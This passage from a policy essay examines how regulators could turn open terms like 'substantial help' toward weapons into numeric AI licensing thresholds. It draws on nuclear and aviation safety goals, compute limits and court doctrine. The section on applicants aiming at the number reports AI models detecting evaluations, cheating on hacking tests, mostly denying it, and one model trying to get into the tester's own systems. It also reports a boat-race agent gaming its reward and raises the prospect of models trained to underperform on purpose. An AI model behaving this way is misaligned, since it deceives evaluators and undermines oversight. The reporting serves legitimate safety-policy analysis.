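Both results are below the 0.1 per cent goals, so a plant that meets the working limits should also meet the goals. The cancer calculation assumes that the containment building, the last barrier around the reactor, fails. The chances of death come from computer models of the weather, the spread of radioactive material and the speed of evacuation. If those models are wrong, the limits may be too loose or too strict. The limits also apply to each reactor separately, although some people live beside two or three.

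The 1986 policy also suggested limiting the chance of a large release of any kind to one in a million per reactor per year. Staff tried for years to define "large" and concluded that this limit would be much stricter than the health goals required. The commission dropped the limit in 1993. Without the health goals to check it against, the proposed number would have been hard to argue against.

The commission accepted the core damage figure as a benchmark in 1990. Since 1998 its staff have used both working limits in guidance for owners who want to change the terms of a plant's licence. Under the 2018 revision of that guidance, staff generally treat a change as very small if it raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year. They will normally consider an increase of up to one in 100,000, but only if the plant's total stays below about one in 10,000. The limits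 for large early releases are ten times lower.

None of these numbers alone determines whether a reactor gets a licence. The law requires "adequate protection" of the public, which the commission has never defined with a number, and the 1986 policy describes the goals as aims rather than requirements. Staff use the numbers mainly to decide which changes need close attention and whether a new regulation is worth its cost.

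Incident data can now provide a rough check on the estimates. At the limit of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, the United States, with about 95 reactors, would have core damage about once a century on average. Worldwide, large power stations have had three well-known accidents with severe core damage (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 7,000, which is a little more frequent than the American limit. The comparison is weak, because Chernobyl's design could not have got an American licence and three events are too few for a reliable rate. But it shows that the estimates were not wildly optimistic, and no similar check exists for AI.

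### How far AI has come

AI regulators most often measure a model by the amount of computation used to train it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, applied requirements to developers that used more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers can calculate the figure before training starts, and two people who count the same training run should get similar answers. Regulators therefore have an agreed way to measure computation, but no incident data that show how much of it makes a model dangerous.

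Experts disagree more about compute thresholds than about most related questions. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements in autumn 2024. The team came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford University. Of the 379 experts they invited, 166 took part, though not all of them finished. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and these were some of the average scores:

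| Statement, in brief | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Nobody should use training compute alone to identify unacceptable risk | 1.20 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
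| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The survey found only weak support for quantitative thresholds, and nearly a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative. The average respondent was exactly neutral about a strict rule that would bar a model from release if its estimated risk exceeded a threshold, mainly because respondents didn't trust current methods of estimating risk. They agreed more strongly than with almost anything else that a company should examine such a model further before releasing it.

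Respondents from companies were less supportive of using compute to pick out models for closer inspection, averaging −0.17 against 0.79 for everyone else. Companies would have to pay for the inspections, but their staff may also know better how little one can tell about a particular model from its compute. The company group was small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Capability thresholds, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a virus, are tied more directly to the danger, and the big developers' scaling policies already use them. Respondents thought such thresholds should trigger extra safeguards (1.21), but agreed just as strongly that the limits of current tests make them hard to set and apply. They also agreed that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities (1.13), and that for many of the possible harms, experts lack a shared account of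 how they would come about (1.06). Much of the causal model that guidance depends on is therefore missing for AI.

Some scientists want "red lines", meaning capabilities that no model should have, whatever its safeguards. A group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed several in 2024. One was that no AI system should "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. This red line uses almost the same open term as the example clause.

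The survey is two years old, and models and tests have changed a lot since. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made respondents more favourable to thresholds. The most useful result is probably that respondents strongly agreed on who shouldn't set thresholds but were unsure how anyone should justify them. They gave nearly equal, lukewarm support to expert opinion, limits borrowed from other industries and cost-benefit analysis.

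The memo *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) came out of a meeting at Oxford of experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. As a way to proceed while the evidence is uneven, it suggests sorting AI systems by expected harm into tiers with names such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and deciding in advance what a developer must do in each. All developers would use comparable tiers so that governments could add up the risk from the whole industry. At present each company assesses its own models, and nobody is responsible for the total risk.

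The method would depend on the kind of harm. Where analysts can estimate probability and severity, they would use numbers. Where they can't, they would describe representative scenarios and judge how much of each had come true. If even that was impossible, they would rely on what the model can do in tests. Caputo and colleagues think numbers suit cyberattacks best, because many organisations already report attacks and because AI will probably cause small losses in weak systems before it causes large ones in strong systems. Analysts could learn from the small losses. Attacks with biological weapons are so rare that analysts would have few early cases to learn from.

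A tier also has to depend on conditions outside the model. The same advice is more dangerous if many capable people want to misuse it, and a developer is poorly placed to know how many there are. The memo therefore makes government institutes responsible for supplying that information. It doesn't specify where the boundaries between tiers should be. In one illustration, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 per cent chance unacceptable, and society would have to decide about anything in between.

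British legislators have raised the same problem. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Britain has a respected institute for testing AI models, but no law on frontier AI that could contain these definitions.

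A pass mark also requires closing several of the other gaps. Without mandatory incident reporting, nobody can collect the data that link a test result to harm. Without a legal right to examine models, the institute can run a repeatable test only on models that companies choose to share. Without independent verification, a regulator has to trust the company's own score.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament and advised by researchers, to decide which risks society should accept. Most experts in the survey preferred a panel that also included companies and the people at risk. To combine the two, a panel could propose a limit and explain what it would mean, and ministers could adopt or reject it. The American nuclear goals similarly went from a committee of experts to a commission appointed by the president.

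### A number for "substantial"

The weapon half of the example clause can go through the same kind of derivation. All the figures here are invented.

The legislature first decides how much extra risk it will accept. Suppose it allows AI models to add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack by novices. If such an attack killed 10,000 people, this limit would allow up to 10 expected deaths a year. Legislators may want a stricter limit, but they have to choose a number.

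Intelligence agencies then estimate that 100 people or groups without scientific training seriously try to build such a weapon each year, and the agency assumes that all of them use a licensed model. It also assumes that they get past the safeguards, because the other half of the clause deals with those. Each attempt can therefore add at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack.

Making the weapon in a laboratory is only one part of an attack. The group also has to get materials, produce enough of the agent, release it effectively and avoid arrest. Suppose a group that succeeds in the laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of managing the rest. The limit on the model's help in the laboratory is then:

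> permitted increase in laboratory success = permitted attacks per year ÷ (attempts per year × chance that laboratory success leads to an attack)
>
> = 0.001 ÷ (100 × 0.0001)
>
> = 0.1, or 10 percentage points

On these figures, a model gives "substantial" help if it raises novices' success rate by more than 10 percentage points. This threshold is the same for every model, and it keeps the total within the legislature's limit no matter which of the models on sale attackers choose. The agency would have to lower the threshold if licensing more models attracted more attackers.

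Testers then recruit novices and give them a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Half of them can use the internet but no AI model, and the other half can also use the applicant's model with its safeguards off. The agency takes "high confidence" to mean that the 95 per cent upper bound on the increase from using the model is below 10 points.

Suppose each group has 200 people, and 20 succeed without the model and 26 with it. The measured increase is 3 percentage points and the upper bound is about 8, so the model passes. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the upper bound would be just over 10 and the model would fail. A developer with a fairly safe model has a reason to pay for a larger trial because it would lower the upper bound, just as extra tests with no successful attacks lower the bound on how often attacks succeed.

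No data support the 1 in 10,000 chance that laboratory success leads to an attack, even though the derivation now looks as complete as the ones for aircraft and reactors. The legislature can choose the acceptable risk, the trial can measure the increase, and police and intelligence records give at least some idea of the number of attempts, but hardly anyone has ever gone from the laboratory to an attack. The best-known case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that failed with anthrax and botulinum toxin before it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had trained scientists and a lot of money, so its record is of little use for predicting what novices with an AI model would do. Researchers can't measure the chance by experiment, because that would involve committing the crime.

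Aviation avoids this problem because a catastrophic failure, by definition, is one that kills people. Nuclear engineers have to estimate how likely a release is to kill a neighbour, but they can use physics and weather records. For weapons, the agency would have to ask experts to guess, and the limit depends heavily on their answer:

| Assumed chance that laboratory success leads to an attack | Permitted increase in laboratory success |
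|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 point |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 points |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 points, so no model could fail |

Reasonable experts could probably defend any of the rows, but the stricter ones would be very hard to test. If 10 per cent of novices succeed without help, showing that a model adds less than 1 percentage point would usually take about 5,000 people in each group, even if the model is useless.

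The agency could still use the 10-point limit if it treated it as the FAA treats one in a billion. It would refuse a licence to any model that exceeded the limit, but a model below it would still have to satisfy the panel on everything the trial left out, such as help with releasing the agent or help for trained chemists. The agency should publish the 1 in 10,000 assumption next to the limit and label it a guess. If later evidence suggested 1 in 1,000, everyone could then see that the limit should fall to 1 point, and that a trial with 200 people in each group could no longer show that a model was below it.

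## When the number stops measuring what the law meant

An agency that adopted the 10-point limit on help for novices would have to notice if the limit stopped working. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), calls this kind of failure governance misspecification, which occurs when a legal rule "relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics". A proxy is something officials can easily identify or measure and use in place of the rule's real purpose.

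The idea comes from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would have to race well to earn them. The program instead drove its boat in tight circles, collecting the same bonuses again and again. The boat hit other boats, occasionally caught fire and never finished the race.

Laws can go wrong in a similar way. In 1992 the US Congress allowed people to copy music at home but made manufacturers of digital recorders pay royalties. Congress expected digital tape to take over, and its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the law didn't cover a device that copied from hard drives. The judges acknowledged that their decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act", which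 was obsolete within six years.

That law was underinclusive, meaning it missed things its purpose required it to cover. An overinclusive law covers things it has no reason to. Either fault can arise because the world changes, applicants aim at the proxy, or lawmakers chose a poor proxy.

### Changing technology

In 1991 the American government restricted exports of supercomputers, which other countries might have used to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary foreign computers soon became that fast, so the government raised the limit six times, to 85 billion in 2000. The limit had grown 436-fold in nine years, roughly doubling every year.

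By then engineers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Anyone could get around the limit by buying more machines, so raising it again would not have helped. The government nevertheless kept the measure until 2006.

Limits on training compute are changing in meaning too, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell 200-fold, from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If the price of computing halved every two years, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 4 and better methods for a factor of 50, so the computation needed would have halved about every eight and a half months.

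Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated a similar halving time of about eight months for language models, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. The effect on a fixed threshold is:

> equivalent computation = threshold × 2^(months elapsed ÷ halving time)

EU legislators agreed on the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. With a halving time of eight months, its meaning shifts like this:

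| Date | 2023-style training that would match a 10^25 run | Computation needed to match a 10^25 model from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| December 2025 | 8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| December 2026 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| December 2027 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

A model trained exactly at the threshold today is therefore about as capable as one that would have needed 23 times as much computation in 2023. Given the plausible range of halving times, that multiple could be anywhere from 6 to 150 over the three years.

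Whether the threshold is now too strict or too lenient depends on its purpose. If legislators wanted to cover every model as capable as the best of 2023, it is too lenient, because developers can now build many such models with far less than 10^25 FLOP. But the AI Act describes the capabilities that create systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. For that purpose the threshold is too strict, since 10^25 FLOP gets cheaper every year and the leading models are now trained with far more.

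A developer that uses less computation isn't necessarily avoiding the law. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that developers would economise on computation even without regulation, because it costs money. In *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) make the more basic criticism that compute was never a good proxy for risk, partly because a small model can do harm in a sensitive setting.

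*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that compute is an imperfect measure and recommends using it only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. That seems right for licensing, because an agency can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, but not to determine whether a model gives substantial help toward a weapon.

### Applicants that aim at the number

A 1967 treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circuit, so it never technically went into orbit. Similarly, after the American government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its leading chips to comply with the limits and sold the new versions there.

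An applicant for a licence can exploit a metric without changing its product. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate by exactly 10 percentage points, which is just enough to fail. It would still pass about 5 per cent of trials by chance. If the developer secretly ran ten trials, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent, and the developer could submit only that trial. The agency can prevent this by making developers register every trial in advance. It would be harder to stop a developer from training its model to do badly on the trial's harmless laboratory task while leaving its knowledge of real weapons intact.

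Benchmarks can also become less useful without anyone intending to cheat. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with automatic tests of whether a model has solved it. The problems come from public projects, so their solutions can end up in training data. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to create the benchmark, said it had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

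A leaked test can make licensing too strict or too lenient, depending on what it measures. If the questions are about dangerous knowledge, a model that has memorised the answers will look more dangerous than it is, and the agency may refuse to license a safe model. If the test consists of attacks on safeguards, a developer can train its filter to block those particular attacks. The filter then gets a perfect score but fails against new attacks, and the agency may license an unsafe model. When the licence concerns mass-casualty weapons, licensing an unsafe model is much worse than refusing a safe one.

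Once a benchmark is saturated, meaning every leading model scores close to 100 per cent on it, the agency can no longer use it to tell a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one, or to clear either.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one recent model often considered that it might be under evaluation. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated, according to *Chinese AI models are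 learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

A test result can still be useful when the model recognises the test. Learner drivers know they are being tested, and the examiner can still see whether they can park, but learns less about whether they will speed next week. For a licence, the important question is how differently a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

Developers have published little about this. Anthropic examined transcripts from an automated audit of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, using tools that read the model's internal states. In 43 per cent of them, the model's apparent belief that it was in a test was connected to a concrete choice, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimated how this belief changed the model's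 behaviour, or even in which direction. An agency that doesn't know the direction can't correct for the effect with a safety margin.

Models sometimes cheat on tests as well. UK AISI found cheating in all five frontier models it checked on hacking tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most wouldn't admit it when asked. UK AISI treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may have missed some attempts. One task was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's own testing systems. It did no damage but set off a security alert. An agency would have learned a lot from the record of what the model did, but nothing from its score on that task.

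### A mistake from the start

Some proxies are wrong from the start. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but its definition of them also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Commentators soon noticed, and the legislature replaced the law. The mistake in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX was harder to see, and 346 people died.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. Under the aviation scheme, Boeing had to classify how severe the effects would be if MCAS activated by mistake. It chose "major" for normal flight, which allowed the failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure is 10,000 times stricter, and no single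 fault may cause one.

The classification depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. Official guidance allowed manufacturers to assume about four seconds, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), which investigated the crashes, found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other cockpit alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

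During development Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful at low speeds, and the software could activate repeatedly. It still relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and 189 people died. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure, killing 157. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that relying on a single sensor had met all the certification requirements, given Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

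The limit of one in 100,000 may have been sensible for major failures. The mistake was classifying this failure as major, which depended on a judgement about how pilots would react that no calculation of sensor reliability could correct. Commercial pressure also makes it hard to treat the case as a simple error. The House committee found notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training.

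An AI agency could make the same kind of mistake by testing only how much a model helps novices when trained chemists were the greater danger. Reviewers should therefore spend at least as much time on how the applicant classified the danger as on its test results.

### Keeping the principle above the metric

The simplest precaution is to use fewer proxies. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that laws address uses and effects and rely on technical proxies only sparingly. When an agency does need a metric, it can keep the original principle in force and let it override the metric, so that passing the novice trial would not guarantee a licence.

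Under the AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as one that does. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

Lawmakers can add a purpose clause to explain what the metric is for and tell officials and judges to interpret it accordingly. Such a clause might have helped the record companies in the Rio case. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends purpose clauses but acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work.

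### Expiry dates and triggers

LawAI calls updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy and expects laws without it to stop covering their targets by default. The halving time gives a rough idea of how often to update a compute threshold:

> longest time between reviews = halving time × log₂(largest shift the agency will tolerate)

If the halving time is eight months, an agency that will tolerate a fourfold shift has to review the threshold at least every 16 months. Yearly reviews would keep the shift below threefold. The eight-year cycle that the EU uses for industrial emissions would allow a shift of about 4,000-fold.

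California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, a disclosure law rather than a licensing law, requires yearly reviews of its definitions. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due by 1 January 2027.

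The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists criteria the department must consider: whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. All of these favour measuring compute over testing capabilities, even if capability tests track the danger more closely. The department can only recommend changes, so an outdated definition stays in force until the legislature acts.

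Agencies often treat compulsory reviews as a formality. An expiry date puts more pressure on agencies because the metric lapses unless somebody renews it. After a lapse, applicants should still have to prove that they meet the underlying principle. If the lapse left no requirement, developers would have a reason to delay the review.

Some changes cannot wait for a scheduled review, so the agency could name events that require an immediate one, such as a leak of the test questions, several models scoring above 95 per cent, a serious incident involving a licensed model, or evidence that models behave differently when they recognise the test. It should also decide in advance what happens to existing licences during the review. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. It told pilots how to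 respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash followed less than five months after the first.

Speed also depends on the agency's legal powers. The Commerce Department took a year to ban Nvidia's modified chips, even though it waived the usual 30-day wait before a new rule takes effect. Gina Raimondo, then its secretary, promised to control any further redesign "the very next day". Developers that set their own thresholds can move faster, but they may relax a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its last two risk reports. Outsiders need to see the reasons for such changes to judge whether the company corrected a bad measure or avoided an inconvenient one.

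### Several measures

An agency can also make a developer pass several different tests, such as a trial with novices, an attack by hired experts and an examination of the model's internal states. Training a model to pass all of them would be harder than training it to pass one, and the agency could keep some questions secret and replace them often. But more tests mean more false alarms. If a safe model has a 10 per cent chance of failing each of three independent tests, it has a 27 per cent chance of failing at least one.

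The tests should also have different weaknesses. If the model recognises every experiment and behaves well in all of them, a third experiment adds little. A review of how customers use the model might add more, but it requires at least a limited release.

### Letting experts overrule a pass

These precautions might not have caught the MCAS mistake, because the metric was current and nobody had leaked a test. Someone had to look at the whole system and reject the classification. An expert body could likewise have the power to recommend against licensing an AI model, even one that passes every test.

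Developers would object that this brings back the uncertainty the metric was supposed to remove. A company could spend a billion dollars on a model, pass the published test and still lose its licence because a nine-person panel felt uneasy. It would have little reason to design for the test, and might hire former officials to guess what the panel wanted.

The objection is a good reason to limit the power, but not to abolish it. The panel could overrule a pass only if it had specific evidence that the test had missed a danger, such as a new way of using the model or signs that the model had recognised it was being tested. The panel would have to publish its reasons within a fixed time, with sensitive details removed. The developer could then answer the evidence or fix the model. After each refusal, the agency would have to revise the test so that the next applicant knew about the problem in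 advance.

Some uncertainty would remain, but much less than under the bare principle. If the panel overruled 1 pass in 50, a developer that passed would have a 98 per cent chance of a licence. A metric that nobody can overrule doesn't give developers complete certainty either. The MAX had met every requirement, but regulators around the world grounded it after the second crash, and in the United States it stayed grounded for 20 months.

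If the panel never uses its power to overrule a passing result, using it may become politically impossible. The agency could avoid this by examining one in ten passing models, chosen at random, in much more depth, so that scrutiny wouldn't imply an accusation. It should be far more reluctant to license a model that failed. If the experts think the limit is too strict, they can change it for every applicant.

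## What courts allow

If a developer's model passes the published test but an expert panel still blocks its licence, the developer will probably sue. It could argue that the legislature had no right to leave the term undefined, that the wording gave no fair warning, that outsiders made the decision, that the agency misread the statute, or that the real requirement was secret. Courts have dealt with all of these arguments in cases about smog, telephone bills, television and toys.

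### Whether a legislature may leave a term open

The US Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress alone. Congress may still leave decisions to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them, a test the Supreme Court set in a 1928 case about tariffs. The test is easy to pass, and the Court has struck down only two statutes for failing it, both in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of oil products without any criterion for when to do so, and the other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for the entire economy.

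The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001). The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air-quality limits that are "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In 1997 the agency revised its limits for ozone and airborne particles. Both can do harm at any concentration above zero, so science alone can't set the limit. An appeal court objected that the EPA had no definite criterion for how much was too much. The Supreme Court said it had never required one. It read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor laxer than necessary, and held that this gave the agency enough guidance.

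The ruling also implies that even excellent guidance from an expert body can't save a criterion that gives the agency no direction. The appeal court had invited the EPA to save the statute by adopting a narrower reading of it, but the justices held that an agency can't cure an unlawful delegation this way, because choosing the missing limit would itself be lawmaking. They also held that the EPA could not consider the cost of compliance, since the provision mentions only health. By the same reasoning, if a statute requires "state of the art" safeguards without mentioning cost, a court might not let the agency excuse a developer that finds them too expensive.

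The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a term closer to "state of the art". Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects whatever amount is "sufficient", and the law defines the subsidised service as an "evolving level" that the FCC updates as technology changes. The challengers wanted a numerical cap. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six of the nine justices, pointed out that a cap of $5 trillion would have met their demand while barely limiting the agency. A word like "sufficient" can bind it more tightly, just as a person asked to order "sufficient" food for five people would not be following instructions if they ordered 500 pizzas.

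Much of the argument depended on the rest of the statute. The FCC may normally subsidise only services that are essential, affordable and already used by a substantial majority of households. The example clause has a clear purpose but no such list of factors. Courts would probably uphold it anyway. However, *Whitman* requires more guidance for a power that affects the whole economy than for one over a narrow technical matter, and a power to license general-purpose AI could come close to affecting the whole economy.

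The test may not stay this lenient. According to SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the court, Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent compared the FCC's power to a "blank check" and questioned the test itself. Four justices had signalled support for a stricter test in 2019, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, but the Court has not adopted one. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority in 2025, wrote that giving such powers to independent agencies, outside the president's control, raises substantial constitutional questions. Congress would therefore take less legal risk by putting AI licensing in an ordinary department.

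In the European Union, the treaties require the legislature to settle the "essential elements" of a subject. It may let the Commission supplement the rest within stated objectives and limits. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats political choices between conflicting interests as essential. The legislation would therefore have to include the decision to refuse models that help weapon builders, while the design of the novice trial could come later. It is less clear whether how much risk of an attack the public should bear is also an essential element, and a cautious legislature would at least state how to weigh that risk. National constitutions add their own tests, though Germany's constitutional court accepted equally open wording in the Kalkar reactor case.

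### Punishing someone under an open term

A term may be clear enough to guide an agency but too vague to justify punishing someone. U.S. due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids and to keep officials from enforcing it as they please. Judges apply these requirements strictly to criminal laws and laws that restrict speech. They are more lenient with business regulation, because companies can take legal advice or ask the regulator before they act.

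In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that posed a "serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. But the court saw no problem with laws that depend on whether someone's actual conduct created a "substantial risk". If the example clause carried criminal penalties, "substantial" would be easier to defend when the agency relied on measured results from the model in question than when it speculated about a typical user.

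Sometimes a court accepts an agency's interpretation but cancels the penalty. In 1995 a federal appeals court accepted the EPA's reading of its rules on disposing of PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, but cancelled a $25,000 fine against General Electric because the company couldn't have worked out that reading beforehand. Television networks won a similar case in 2012 because the FCC had tightened its policy on brief nudity and swearing after their programmes were broadcast, then applied the new policy to them. ABC affiliates had faced fines of about $1.24 million for seven seconds of nudity.

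A licence avoids part of this problem because the developer learns how the agency interprets the terms before it releases the model. If the agency decides in June that "state of the art" now includes a conversation monitor, it can require one from new applicants and, after a reasonable time, from existing licence holders. But it would probably lose in court if it fined a developer for not having one in March. EU courts would reach much the same result through their principle of legal certainty.

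### Whether outsiders may fill the term in

American courts are more suspicious of handing power to private parties than to agencies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry, including competitors whose interests conflicted with theirs. Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld it in 1940.

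The telephone fund raised the same issue, because a private company owned by an association of carriers estimates each quarter how much money the fund will need. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement because the estimates take effect only if the FCC approves them, no matter how rarely it changes them. The Court also rejected the theory that an open term and a private adviser, each lawful alone, could be unlawful together. An AI agency could therefore adopt everything its panel recommended, as long as it kept the power to refuse.

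Experts can even make decisions that bind companies if a politician supervises the experts closely enough. *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* concerned a task force of volunteer medical experts whose top ratings require most health insurers to cover a preventive service free of charge. Although the statute describes the task force as independent, the Supreme Court upheld the members' appointments because the health secretary can dismiss them at will and block their recommendations before they take effect. Congress could give an AI panel similar power under similar control, but a cabinet secretary could then remove the whole panel the week before a vote.

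Committees that only advise must follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. An agency that sets up a committee with members from outside government must publish a charter, balance the points of view, announce meetings in advance and normally hold them in public. It can close a session to protect classified information or trade secrets. If the agency breaks these rules, a court may bar it from using the committee's work. In 1994 a federal appeals court barred the US Fish and Wildlife Service from using a scientific panel's report on the Alabama sturgeon, a rare fish, because the service had not followed the Act. A developer that lost its licence on a panel's advice would therefore have reason to check whether the agency had followed it.

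The EU's equivalent is the Meroni doctrine, named after an Italian steel company. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni refused to pay, and in 1958 the Court of Justice took its side. The court held that an institution may hand over only clearly defined executive powers, which judges can check against objective criteria. Wide discretion involves political choices, which must stay with the institution responsible for them.

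The court relaxed this rule in 2014. Britain had challenged the power of ESMA, the EU's financial markets agency, to ban short selling (bets that a price will fall) in an emergency. ESMA has to judge whether the stability of the financial system is under threat, which takes a good deal of discretion. The judges upheld the power because ESMA is a public body, the legislation set conditions for using the power, and courts could review ESMA's decisions. An EU agency for AI licensing could have similar powers on similar conditions, but a private standards body or an unaccountable panel could not. The AI Office avoids the problem because it is part of the Commission.

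### Who has the last word on meaning

From 1984 to 2024, American judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) gives an example. The Department of Energy could set efficiency rules for "small electric motors", and manufacturers argued that motors of 1 to 3 horsepower were not small. A court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule.

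The U.S. Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves. The agency's view counts only as far as its reasoning persuades them, so the manufacturers would have a better chance today.

Congress can still give an agency discretion. The justices named "appropriate" and "reasonable" as words that leave agencies flexibility, in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. *Chevron* had never governed discretion that Congress expressly granted, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024), so the end of *Chevron* did not remove that discretion. In such cases, judges ask whether the agency stayed within its powers and used them sensibly. Before the decision, the Institute for Law & AI advised Congress to explicitly authorise agencies to define terms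 such as "frontier model".

Under the example clause, a judge would decide whether "the model" means the model with its safeguards on or off, because that depends on how the sentence is read. Deciding how much help is "substantial" looks more like a judgement for the agency. Either the judge or the agency could end up defining "high confidence", and a judge might choose a dictionary meaning that statisticians don't use. Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty by adding a sentence that lets the agency define all three terms.

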